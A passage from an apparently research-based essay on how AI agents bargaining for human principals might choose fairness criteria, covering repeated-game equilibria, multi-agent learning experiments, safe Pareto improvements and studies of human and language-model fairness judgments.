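| Equal gains, leximin | (3, 3) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Nash product | (4, 2.5) | 2 | 0.67 |
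| Easiest mixture to sustain | (5.5, 1.75) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Limit for the sum | (7, 1) | 1 | No number is enough |

Equal gains is the hardest of the first three criteria to sustain, because agent 1 has the strongest temptation and gets the least for resisting it. The mixture that is easiest to sustain gives agent 1 a gain over the fallback six times as large as agent 2's, in proportion to their temptations. So if the agents expect to meet only a few more times, stability is a reason to move part of the way from equal gains towards the sum.

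The ranking changes if the agents are patient but unsure of each other's payoffs. Agent 2's average gain over mutual defection is 2 under equal gains, 1.5 under the Nash product and zero at the limit for the sum. If agent 2 could secure 1.2 by leaving, (7, 1) would fail however long the relationship lasted, while the other two agreements would still give it well above 1.2. Agents that want to maximise the sum therefore have to accept less than the limit. With nine further rounds expected, the best they can sustain is about (6.78, 1.11).

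Milder punishments deter cheating only if the players are more patient. Binmore observes that traders in the Antwerp diamond market exclude a suspected cheat for good, but that people usually punish members of their own circle lightly, since the next offender may be a friend or themselves. Tit-for-tat, which repeats the other side's last move, is too mild to sustain equal gains in this game, because agent 1 could alternate between defecting and cooperating and average 4.5 instead of 3. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, four rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter agent 1 from cheating on (3, 3), and three are enough for the Nash agreement.

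This assumes that the agents are self-interested. Two agents built to maximise the sum would play (9, 0) in a single meeting without any threats. But agent 2's principal would then have good reason to replace its agent with a selfish one, so the same limit would apply when the principals chose their agents.

### Binmore's argument about enforcement

The folk theorem leaves many possible agreements, and Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way to choose among them. On this view, people follow a fairness norm because it coordinates them on an equilibrium, as the convention of driving on the left does, and only equilibria can survive without an outside enforcer. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* divides the argument into three claims: lasting conventions are equilibria of the repeated "game of life", cultural transmission and competition between groups favour the efficient ones, and people use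 fairness norms to select among those that remain.

Binmore traces the norms to food sharing. Two foragers who don't know which of them will be lucky on a given day can insure each other by agreeing to share. In Rawls's original position, people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. This requires one more step, because they must imagine being somebody else rather than their own unlucky future selves.

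*Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) argues that the original position leads to a utilitarian agreement, as Harsanyi thought, when there is an outside enforcer. Without one, people will cheat on the procedure whenever they can, so the procedure must give nobody a reason to cheat, which leads to equal gains.

In the concert game, two people with an even chance of being either principal, like Harsanyi's impartial observer, would choose Bach and sign an enforceable contract for it. Without enforcement, whoever turns out to be agent 2's principal gets 1 while the other gets 4, and can ask why an imaginary draw should bind anyone. That person would want to draw again, whereas at (2, 2) neither would gain from another draw.

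This suggests that AI agents should maximise the sum on platforms that can enforce agreements, and equalise gains where nothing can enforce them. But Binmore warns that enforcers are also players with their own interests, and this applies to a company that runs a marketplace.

One reason to doubt the rule is that stability by itself doesn't exclude Bach. Agent 2's principal can resent the outcome and still do no better by going to Stravinsky alone. Another reason is that the argument only works if the disadvantaged party can reopen the agreement, and many parties can't.

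Repetition can also enforce the sum if the roles change. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round who has agent 1's role in the asymmetric prisoner's dilemma. If the agents always play the outcome with the largest total, each expects 4.5 per round, 3.5 more than from mutual defection. The agent in the weaker role gives up only 1 by cooperating, so this arrangement is sustainable if the agents expect at least 0.29 further rounds. Mutual cooperation in every round still requires 3 expected further rounds. The sum is therefore easier to sustain here than equal gains, without an outside enforcer. Binmore's conclusion is more plausible when roles are permanent.

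The meaning of "equal" in Binmore's theory also changes over time. His egalitarian rule divides each party's gain by a *social index*, which represents how much people in the culture think the party deserves, and equalises the results. Binmore expects social evolution to adjust these indices until the rule selects the Nash solution. In the concert game, the indices would then be 2 for agent 1's principal and 1 for agent 2's, because the Nash gains are 3 and 1.5. When payoffs are divided by these indices, they sum to 3 at either concert, so even the utilitarian rule no longer favours another outcome over the Nash solution. An old enough "egalitarian" norm would then mostly give the parties what they could have got by bargaining.

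The historical evidence fits Binmore's theory, but it also fits other explanations. Binmore points to hunter-gatherer societies in the Kalahari, Greenland, Australia and Brazil that share food, especially meat, on very egalitarian terms and tolerate no bosses. He also cites psychological experiments in which people divide gains in proportion to worth. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* explains proportional shares differently. In its model, individuals choose their partners, and their other opportunities determine the proportions. Agents that can easily switch partners may fit this model better than Binmore's model of two foragers.

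### Computing a fair equilibrium

Designers can use software to compute agreements and the threats that support them, rather than wait for norms to evolve. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find an equilibrium of any repeated two-player game with a payoff table. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the game.

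Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the approach to games in which each round consists of many moves. Their algorithm, FolkEgal, looks for the equal-gains outcome. In the asymmetric prisoner's dilemma it would work as follows:

1. Compute the security levels, (1, 1), and use them as the fallback.
2. Find the best outcome for each agent, (9, 0) and (0, 4).
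3. Find weights that make these two outcomes score the same. Weights of 4 and 9 give both a score of 36.
4. Find the outcome with the highest weighted score. This is (3, 3), with 39, and it gives both agents the same gain over the fallback.
5. Add the threat to defect if the other side does.

If step 4 finds an outcome with unequal gains, the algorithm replaces one of the two earlier outcomes with it and repeats the search. Each repetition at least halves the remaining area. At the end, the agents may have to alternate between two outcomes.

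In the concert game, the choice of fallback changes what equal gains requires. If the fallback is the players' security levels, (4/3, 2/3), equal gains requires Bach in two weeks out of nine, for average payoffs of about (2.44, 1.78). If the fallback is (0, 0), equal gains requires Stravinsky every week. The Nash solution is an even mixture of the two in both cases.

Munoz de Cote and Littman compared FolkEgal with a method that computes a correlated equilibrium move by move, in five games where two players walk across a grid to reach goals. The table shows three of the games.

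| Game | Correlated equilibrium at each move | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | (88.3, 43.7) | (83.6, 83.6) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | (46.5, 46.5) | (88.8, 88.8) |
| Asymmetric start | (32.1, 42.1) | (37.2, 37.2) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the designers expected both players to walk to their own distant goals. FolkEgal found a slightly better solution, in which one player waits beside the nearer shared goal until the other reaches its private goal, and they swap roles each round. In the asymmetric game, FolkEgal mixes the payoffs (32.1, 42.1) and (85, −10). The second player can secure 0 by standing still, so it would never accept (85, −10) every time. Maximising the sum without regard to security levels would select that outcome anyway, which would raise the total by less than one point and leave the second player 52 points worse off.

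A criterion doesn't have to equalize gains to be computed efficiently. *Solving Stochastic Games*, by Mac Dermed and Isbell, presents a solver that takes the type of equilibrium, the threat and the bargaining solution as separate inputs, so a designer can replace one criterion with another. The size of the game still grows exponentially with the number of players.

Equilibria are also harder to find in larger groups, and earlier results suggested that finding them was intractable. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that it is tractable if the players have limited computing power, can remember past play and can use public-key encryption. Encryption lets players coordinate a punishment that the target can't predict.

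### Whether learning agents take turns

Agents that learn by trial and error may never find these equilibria. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a game where agents race for a jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The fair and efficient solution is to take turns.

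The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Papadopoulos and colleagues scored every run of $n$ consecutive races among $n$ agents, with 1 for perfect turn-taking and lower scores for repeat winners and ties. With two agents, the score is 0.25 if the same agent always wins. The figures below are for agents that could remember who won the previous race.

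| Agents | Turn-taking score after learning | Score of agents acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

The trained agents took turns less well than agents that moved at random. Their scores rose early in training and then fell as they stopped experimenting. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that an agent can't easily learn that losing now leads to winning later, especially while the others are changing their behaviour too. A version with a neural network did no better with three agents. These were simple independent learners, though, so the result provides little evidence about agents that can talk or plan. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, some pairs of people alternated almost perfectly in a related game, and turn-taking was more common when they could see each other's movements.

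Ordinary fairness measures missed the failure because they compare total rewards, which don't show the order of wins. With five trained agents, the lowest total was 96% of the highest, which looks almost perfectly fair. Fifty weeks of Bach followed by fifty of Stravinsky gives each agent the same average reward as alternating, but it requires agent 2's principal to trust that the relationship will last long enough for the second half.

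Training agents on the total can produce unequal totals as well. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, used a game in which a green and a red agent collect coins, 15 out of 16 of them green. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking one of the other agent's colour costs the other agent 2. For every 16 coins, the criteria would select these outcomes if the agents played perfectly and measured their gains from zero:

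| Criterion | Green coins that red takes | Payoffs (green, red) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | (15, 1) | 16 |
| Nash product | 2 | (9, 3) | 12 |
| Equal gains | 3.5 | (4.5, 4.5) | 9 |

Equality is expensive here, because red gains 1 for every 2 that it costs green, and green also loses the coin itself.

In Kim and Sycara's method, each agent compares its own expected return with the group's average. When improving one would harm the other, the agent improves whichever is lower and removes the part of the change that would harm the other. In the coin game, the Gini coefficient was 0.01 with this method, compared with 0.47 for agents trained on the collective return and 0.51 for agents trained only on their own. In Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, the figures were 0.22, 0.56 and 0.52, and the method's average return was comparable to that of collective training.

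Kim and Sycara prove that the agents' returns converge if conflicts between the two goals keep recurring, but they acknowledge that this may not happen in practice. They also assume that every agent uses the same method. Green's restraint comes from its training, not from any threat by red, so a principal might well gain by replacing green with a selfish agent.

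## What happens when agents apply different criteria

Kim and Sycara's agents all learned by the same method, but principals who build their agents separately may choose different methods and criteria. Suppose that in the concert game agent 1 maximises the sum and agent 2 equalises gains. Agent 1 goes to Bach, agent 2 goes to Stravinsky, and both principals get 0. If the agents swap criteria, each goes to the concert that the other agent's principal prefers, and both principals still get 0. Both principals would do better if the agents randomised separately, which gives average payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3.

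### Training fair agents separately

Stastny and colleagues began the experimental work on this problem with four repeated games. The prisoner's dilemma and a symmetric coin game, in which each agent should leave the other's coins alone, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are the concert game and an asymmetric coin game where two coins appear at a time. In the asymmetric game, the agents can collect the "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, while the "disagreement" coin is for one agent alone. The agents' total payoff is highest if they always collect the cooperation coin, but one agent then benefits more than the other.

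The agents learned by one of two methods:

- *LOLA* (learning with opponent-learning awareness) has no explicit welfare criterion. Each agent adjusts its behaviour partly to influence what the other will learn next.
- *Approximate Markov tit-for-tat* takes a criterion as an input. The agent learns one policy that maximises the criterion and another that minimises the other agent's reward. It follows the first and switches to the second for a while if it detects cheating.

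Stastny and colleagues used two criteria for tit-for-tat, the sum of the agents' rewards and an *inequity-averse* criterion, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the agents' recent rewards. If the penalty is large enough, the inequity-averse criterion selects Stravinsky. They compared *self-play*, where agents meet the partner they trained with, to *cross-play*, where they meet an agent from a different training run.

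Comparing results across games requires a score that doesn't favour either criterion. If $d$ is the outcome when cooperation fails, the score of an outcome $x$ is

$$\max_{w}\ \frac{w(x)-w(d)}{\max_y w(y)-w(d)},$$

where $w$ ranges over the criteria in the experiment. Both concerts score 1, because each is best by one of the criteria, and a mismatch scores 0.

In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the concert game and the asymmetric coin game, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same criterion and sharply between agents with different ones. An earlier draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the average payoffs of the tit-for-tat agents in the concert game over 40 training runs:

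| Criteria | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| Both inequity-averse | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| One of each | – | (0.00, 0.00) |

LOLA agents received average payoffs of (2.69, 1.34) in self-play. In cross-play they received (1.30, 0.70), which is about what they would get by randomising independently. Nobody had given these agents a welfare criterion, but nearly every training run settled on always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky or alternating, which are the best outcomes under the sum, the inequity-averse criterion and the Nash product respectively. So developers can't avoid normative disagreement by leaving the criterion out.

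The table may make a shared criterion look more reliable than it is. In the published experiments, some agents trained on the sum learned to go to Stravinsky, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* also points out that agents can satisfy the same criterion in incompatible ways. Two agents that follow the Nash product by alternating between the concerts will never meet if they start at different concerts.

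The same essay argues that agents need compatible beliefs too. Suppose an agent loses 4 by giving in to a threat and 10 if the other side carries it out. The agent should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real. If the threatener wrongly expects the agent to believe this, the threatener may commit to the threat and then have to carry it out, which is bad for both.

### Mistaking fairness for cheating

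Repeating the game doesn't help agents that use tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat reacts only to cheating. It detects cheating by comparing the reward the other agent got with the reward that agent would have got by following the first agent's plan. In the concert game, agent 2 gains nothing by sitting alone at Stravinsky, so agent 1 detects no cheating and keeps going to Bach, even though the two miss each other every evening.

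In the asymmetric coin game, the agents make the opposite mistake. An inequity-averse agent that benefits less from the cooperation coins will sometimes take a disagreement coin as compensation. Its sum-maximising partner sees it depart from the plan and profit, just as a cheat would, and punishes it by refusing to help collect more coins.

Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* agents, each of which has a set of acceptable criteria. If the other agent departs from the plan, a norm-adaptive agent checks whether the other is following a different criterion. If so, the norm-adaptive agent draws again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that still looks like cheating. In the concert game, two agents that accept both criteria and draw again at random after every mismatch lose one evening on average before they meet. Cooperation failed only when the two sets shared no criterion.

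The scores in the asymmetric coin game were as follows, with the first agent's set in the rows and the second agent's in the columns:

| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Applying different criteria was very harmful in one arrangement (0.12) and harmless in the other (0.92), probably because the disadvantaged agent in the harmless case was the one maximising the sum, so it never took the compensation its partner would have allowed.

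### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's criterion. The draft shows this with a simpler procedure, in which the agents announce their sets and draw a criterion at random from the overlap. In the concert game, the choices that matter are these:

| | Agent 2 accepts both | Agent 2 accepts only inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts both | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
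| Agent 1 accepts only the sum | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

This is a game of Chicken, where insisting corresponds to driving straight. With these payoffs, an agent does better by insisting only if it thinks the other agent is less than one-third likely to insist. If the principals didn't care which concert they went to, neither agent would have any reason to insist.

Stastny and colleagues also show that avoiding exploitability limits how well agents can do. Suppose agent 1's policy is part of an equilibrium at Bach and agent 2's is part of an equilibrium at Stravinsky. When the two meet, agent 1 can't get more than 2, its payoff in the Stravinsky equilibrium. If it could, it would gain by switching to its Bach policy in that equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, agent 2 can't get more than 1, so the best possible outcome is (2, 1). An agent that adapts well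 enough to do better than this gives its partner a reason to be stubborn.

Work since these experiments has been mostly theoretical, and much of it is about how to limit the damage when neither side will give up its criterion.

### Making greed unprofitable

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives (8, 8) in total and mutual cooperation gives (12, 12). Agent 1 thinks (12, 12) is fair, while agent 2 thinks (11, 13) is. If agent 1 accepted (11, 13), other agents would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because agent 2 then gets less than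 the 12 it would get under agent 1's fair deal. Both get more than the 8 they would get from mutual defection.

An agent can also apply this idea by accepting unfair offers at random. Suppose agent 2 thinks (2, 2) is fair and agent 1 will go only to Bach. If agent 2 accepts Bach slightly less than half the time, the expected payoffs are about (2, 0.5), with agent 1 getting slightly less than 2, so agent 1 gains nothing by insisting on Bach. Both agents do better than if they never met, but if agent 1 is an honest utilitarian, they lose a lot compared with always meeting at Bach.

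In a reply to the post, one reader proposes giving each agent the payoff that the other agent considers fair for it. A sum-maximising agent 1 thinks agent 2 should get 1, and an equal-gains agent 2 thinks agent 1 should get 2, so the result is (2, 1), the same as Stastny and colleagues' limit. The agents could reach it by rolling a shared die to choose between Bach, Stravinsky and staying apart with equal probability. Another reader objects that each agent's payoff then doesn't depend on its own idea of fairness, so nothing discourages it from granting the other agent very little out of spite. Yudkowsky's version discourages this, because each step away from the fair deal reduces the greedy agent's payoff.

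*Cooperative Oracles* turns the idea into a formal procedure. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the agents choose the best outcome that belongs to every set. The sets always overlap if they meet a continuity condition, which implies that an agent always has an acceptable response to what the others do. In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could get 1 each by cooperating, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit an agent falls short of 1.1, it requires the other's payoff to be 0.1 further below 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each, so two fairly small biases reduce the gain by almost a quarter.

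These methods require an agent to know how much the other side gains from each deal, including whether it has a better offer elsewhere. They also work as a deterrent only if the other side can predict the agent's policy. Yudkowsky assumes that the agents can read each other's source code. Finally, the agent must be committed to wasting some of the gains when the other side demands too much.

### Bargaining over the rule

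Agents could instead bargain over which bargaining rule to use. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) describes a procedure in which each side submits a rule and claims the payoff that the rule gives it. If the claims are incompatible, the procedure removes every outcome that gives either side more than it claimed. Both sides then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and so on.

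Suppose that in the concert game with a third concert worth (6, 0), agent 1 submits the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and agent 2 submits the Nash solution. Agent 1 claims 3.6 and agent 2 claims 1.5, which they can't both have. Removing the excluded outcomes doesn't change the Nash solution, but it lowers agent 1's best possible payoff from 6 to 3.6. Agent 1's Kalai–Smorodinsky claim therefore falls to 3.27, then to 3.13 and 3.06, and approaches 3, so the agents end up at the Nash solution, (3, 1.5). Submitting the Nash solution is an equilibrium of this procedure in every bargaining problem.

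Van Damme's result covers only rules that are unaffected by the scale of payoffs, which excludes the sum and equal gains. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a procedure that allows all bargaining rules and any number of players, and it still leads to the Nash solution. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's procedure can also waste payoff, and proposes a modification. If the agents in the example swap rules, they claim and receive only 3 and 1.2, although (3, 1.5) is available.

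Which rule wins depends on the procedure, so this is a weaker argument for the Nash solution than it may seem. If the agents drew one of the two submitted rules at random, agent 1 would do better to submit the sum, which selects (6, 0), and agent 2 would do better to submit equal gains, which selects (2, 2). Agreeing on a procedure therefore largely settles which rule the agents will use. They also have to know the available payoffs and the fallback, and commit to accepting the result.

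### Making disagreement cheaper

*Safe Pareto improvements* reduce the harm from the disagreement without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines them as changes to the agents' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played. In the paper's example, two countries appoint commissions to decide whether to claim a desert by force. If both send armies, they go to war and get payoffs of (−3, −3). The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choice as before and should make the same demands, but if both demand the desert, the countries get (1, 1) instead of (−3, −3).

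The concertgoers could do something similar. Each agent writes down a concert, and they go to it if they wrote the same one. If they wrote different ones, they toss a fair coin to choose between them, which gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). However, each agent must choose what to write as if a mismatch were worth nothing. The principals don't need to agree on a criterion or predict what their agents will write.

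They need binding instructions that apply only if the other side gives matching ones. They also rely on the assumption that agents play equivalent games in the same way, which is their weak point. An agent that knows a mismatch leads to a coin toss has good reason to insist on its favourite. If both insist, agent 2's principal gets 1.5, which is a loss if agent 1 would otherwise have agreed to Stravinsky.

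It is also hard to check what another agent really cares about. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the agents pursue their true payoffs but requires the new game to be a rescaled version of the old one. Without side payments, no such improvement exists in the concert game. With payments, the best one gives (4, 1) if both write Bach, (3, 2) if both write Stravinsky and (2, 0) if they disagree. Agent 1's new payoffs are half the old ones plus 2, so its incentives don't change. But agent 2's principal gains nothing, and so has little reason to sign.

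In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, the principals sell a contract to an outsider in advance. Whatever the agents write, the concertgoers go to Bach, for a total of 5, and use payments to give each principal what the written choices would have given them. The buyer gets the remainder, which is 5 if the written choices don't match, 1 if both are Stravinsky and nothing if both are Bach. A buyer who expected the agents to randomise separately would pay up to 3 for the contract, and a sale at that price would raise the principals' expected total from 2 to 5. The scheme only works if payoffs can be transferred like money and the sale doesn't affect what the agents write.

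They also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Their methods found improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger, especially with payments. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they let one side gain at the other's expense.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution to that problem for programs that can read each other's code. The programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result is wasteful, each lists the improvements it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that an agent loses nothing by accepting improvements that give the other agent no more than the other agent would get from its worst efficient outcome.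 In the concert game, this again guarantees the agents at least (2, 1). Agent 1 could have had 2 by giving in and going to Stravinsky, so getting 2 after a failed demand for Bach doesn't reward it for being stubborn. The argument assumes that agents are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

There is little evidence yet on whether real systems would use any of this. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a plan to test whether current models reason in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

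### Sharing a criterion or choosing the right one

In a single concert game, whether the agents share a criterion matters more than which criterion they share. Any shared criterion gives a total payoff of between 4 and 5, while a clash gives 0. Each principal gets half of their best payoff even under the criterion that suits them least.

Over a long relationship, the choice of criterion can matter more. Flexible agents may lose only an evening or so before they settle on a common criterion, but that criterion then affects every later meeting. A hundred evenings of Bach give agent 1's principal 200 more, and agent 2's principal 100 less, than a hundred evenings of Stravinsky.

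Different criteria don't always clash, either. An agent that maximises the sum is indifferent between all prices for the broken bike, so it can accept the $55 that an equal-gains agent proposes. In a single round of the asymmetric prisoner's dilemma, a sum-maximising agent 1 defects and an equal-gains agent 2 cooperates, for payoffs of (9, 0). This maximises the total payoff, but agent 2's principal would have been better off with mutual defection. The result would be the same if both agents maximised the sum, so for agent 2's principal, which criteria the agents apply matters more than whether they apply the same one.

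Sharing a criterion therefore matters most when agents meet rarely, can't make side payments and lose a lot if their criteria differ. In those cases, a designer should probably give an agent several acceptable criteria and have it sometimes refuse to deal with partners who never compromise. Agents would lose even less with a common default, if their principals could agree on who should set it.

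## What people and language models judge to be fair

When people judge a division, they care about the total, about whoever gets least and about equality, and the weight they give each depends on the question. Language models are even less consistent. Experiments therefore don't show that most people use the same rule, which would have made that rule an obvious candidate for a common default. The experiments in this section ask for a judgment about a division that nobody on the other side can respond to, so they don't test how people or models bargain.

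### What people choose

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had groups of students agree on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would get. Most groups chose to maximize the average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and very few chose to maximize the lowest income (maximin). *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) cites this result as evidence that people prefer the sum to maximin, while *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) cites it as evidence that people sometimes put the worst-off first.

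Engelmann and Strobel (2004) asked students to choose among three divisions of money between themselves and two other people. The total payoff and the smallest payoff both helped explain the choices, while dislike of inequality as such explained little. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that these students came from economics and business courses, and that people from other fields care less about the total.

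Equality mattered much more in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (2007), a questionnaire study by Herreiner and Puppe. Respondents proposed the fairest way to divide a few items, given how much each recipient valued them. Hosseini and Khanna reproduce the answers. In one question, two people value three items at (49, 46, 5) and (47, 48, 5). About 70% of respondents gave each person their favourite item and left the third unassigned, for payoffs of (49, 48). Only 23% gave the third item to the second person, which raised the payoffs to (49, 53).

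Under the sum, leximin and the Nash product, it is better to hand out the spare item, because doing so helps one person and leaves the other no worse off. The respondents may have wanted to keep the payoffs close together, or to prevent envy, since the first person would value the second person's two items at 51 and their own share at 49. Economists call a division *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

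Answers to another question suggest that people care about equality apart from envy. Three people divide three items and 5 units of money, and one division gives each of them a share they value at exactly 45. It isn't envy-free, because the third person would rather have the first person's item, but 55% of respondents proposed it. Another 13% proposed a division that was envy-free and Pareto-optimal. Only 5% proposed one with the highest total value, 140 instead of 135, which would leave the first person with at most the 5 units of money. The equal division is also optimal under leximin and the Nash product, so we can't tell from the answers which rule, if any, the respondents had in mind.

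### The sum against the Nash product

Moore and colleagues compared the sum and the Nash product directly. Their participants imagined that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of 33 people, and picked the "best compromise". Depending on the item, the proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. In one item, they would cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

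| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Smallest | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 1 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 1 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 51 | 132,651 |

The sum selects the second proposal and the Nash product selects the third. The researchers generated scenarios like this at random and sampled 18 in which the two rules selected different proposals. To help with the numbers, they showed some participants a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both. The participants were adults in the United States recruited online, and only about one in five applicants passed the required chart-reading test.

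| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose neither | Chose the shared proposal when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 | 37 | 63 | 56 of 132 |
| Area | 165 of 216 | 26 | 25 | 97 of 132 |
| Volume | 145 of 216 | 38 | 33 | 85 of 132 |
| Both | 158 of 216 | 24 | 34 | 100 of 132 |

The product was clearly the most popular choice in every condition. The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the rule they illustrated, because people chose the product most often when they saw the area chart, which displays the sum.

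In the last column, though, people without charts chose the product rule's proposal 54% of the time when the sum rule selected a different one, but only 42% of the time when both rules selected it. Guessing would have given 33%. If people were applying either rule, even roughly, they should not have chosen a proposal less often when both rules selected it. Something else about the proposals probably attracted them.

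### Does a liking for equal splits explain the result?

The obvious candidate is equality. In the main set of scenarios, every payoff was 1, 51 or 101, so three groups can have ten different combinations of payoffs, ignoring which group gets what. The sum and the product rank only one pair of these in opposite orders, (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51), which is the pair in the example. In a few other pairs the sums are tied, and the more even combination always has the higher product. So anyone who liked even outcomes would tend to agree with the product rather than the sum in these scenarios.

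A taste for exactly equal splits can't be the whole explanation, because people still favoured the product when Moore and colleagues also ran scenarios with payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 101, where such splits are rare. People didn't care only about equality either, since they again tended to choose the proposal with the highest product when a different proposal had the smallest gaps between groups.

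However, a rule that values both the total and equality fits just as well. The researchers tested a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. With a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 (only the total counts) to 1 (only the gaps count), this rule always agreed with the product in the main set. In the example, average savings are about $68 under the second proposal and $51 under the third, but the average gap between groups is about $67 under the second and zero under the third. Subtracting a third of the gap from the average leaves about $45 for the second proposal and $51 for the third, so the rule favors the equal split.

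Moore and colleagues conclude that people have contractualist intuitions about compromise, but doubt that anyone multiplies payoffs in their head. The results more firmly support the weaker claim that most participants refused a higher total if it left one group with almost nothing. The wording of the question may have encouraged these refusals, since "compromise" suggests that every side should get something.

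### How often the two rules disagree

Moore and colleagues also applied both rules to three existing datasets. The rules disagreed in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and in 1% of cases from a dataset of judgments about everyday behaviour. For Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action, they report 15%, but the accompanying counts (1,521 of 98,694) come to 1.5%.

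In one of the disputed cases, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, to patch up the couple's relationship. The dataset lists considerations such as loyalty to Jake and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived. If each consideration counts as a party with its own payoff, maximizing the sum of the payoffs favors not sending the flowers, while maximizing their product favors sending them.

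The researchers call these figures ballpark estimates because they depend heavily on how one turns each case into numbers. In their own randomly generated scenarios, the rate was 0.8% with payoffs of 1, 51 and 101 but 17% with payoffs drawn from the whole range. A low rate can still matter for an agent that makes millions of decisions. It is also weak evidence about bargaining problems, where the parties' interests conflict by definition.

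### Early results from language models

The same study tested language models, of which the June 2023 version of GPT-4 performed best. Without a description of either calculation, GPT-4 chose the product's proposal in 63 of 72 answers when the two rules disagreed and never chose the sum's, a stronger tendency than people showed. But this may not reflect a preference for the product, because when the rules agreed, GPT-4 chose their shared proposal in only 16 of 40 answers, which is close to guessing. Claude 3 Opus showed the same pattern, choosing the product's proposal in 67 of 72 answers and the shared proposal in 18 of 40.

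GPT-4 could usually identify the proposal with the largest sum or product when asked for it, so arithmetic wasn't the problem. Its near-perfect score in the first test is therefore poor evidence that it was using the product. These models are also several generations old, so their scores may not apply to current ones.

### Proposing a division and picking one from a list

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire to four models from 2024, a hundred times each, and compared the answers with those of the original respondents. The table shows the percentage of proposals with each property, and a proposal can have more than one.

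| | Smallest possible gap | Envy-free | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 36.2 |

The models often proposed envy-free divisions but rarely equal ones. In the problem with money, 55% of people proposed giving everyone 45. GPT-4o proposed this in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did.

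The researchers then had the models choose from a list of four or five divisions. GPT-4o now picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it. One of the five problems was new and had these options:

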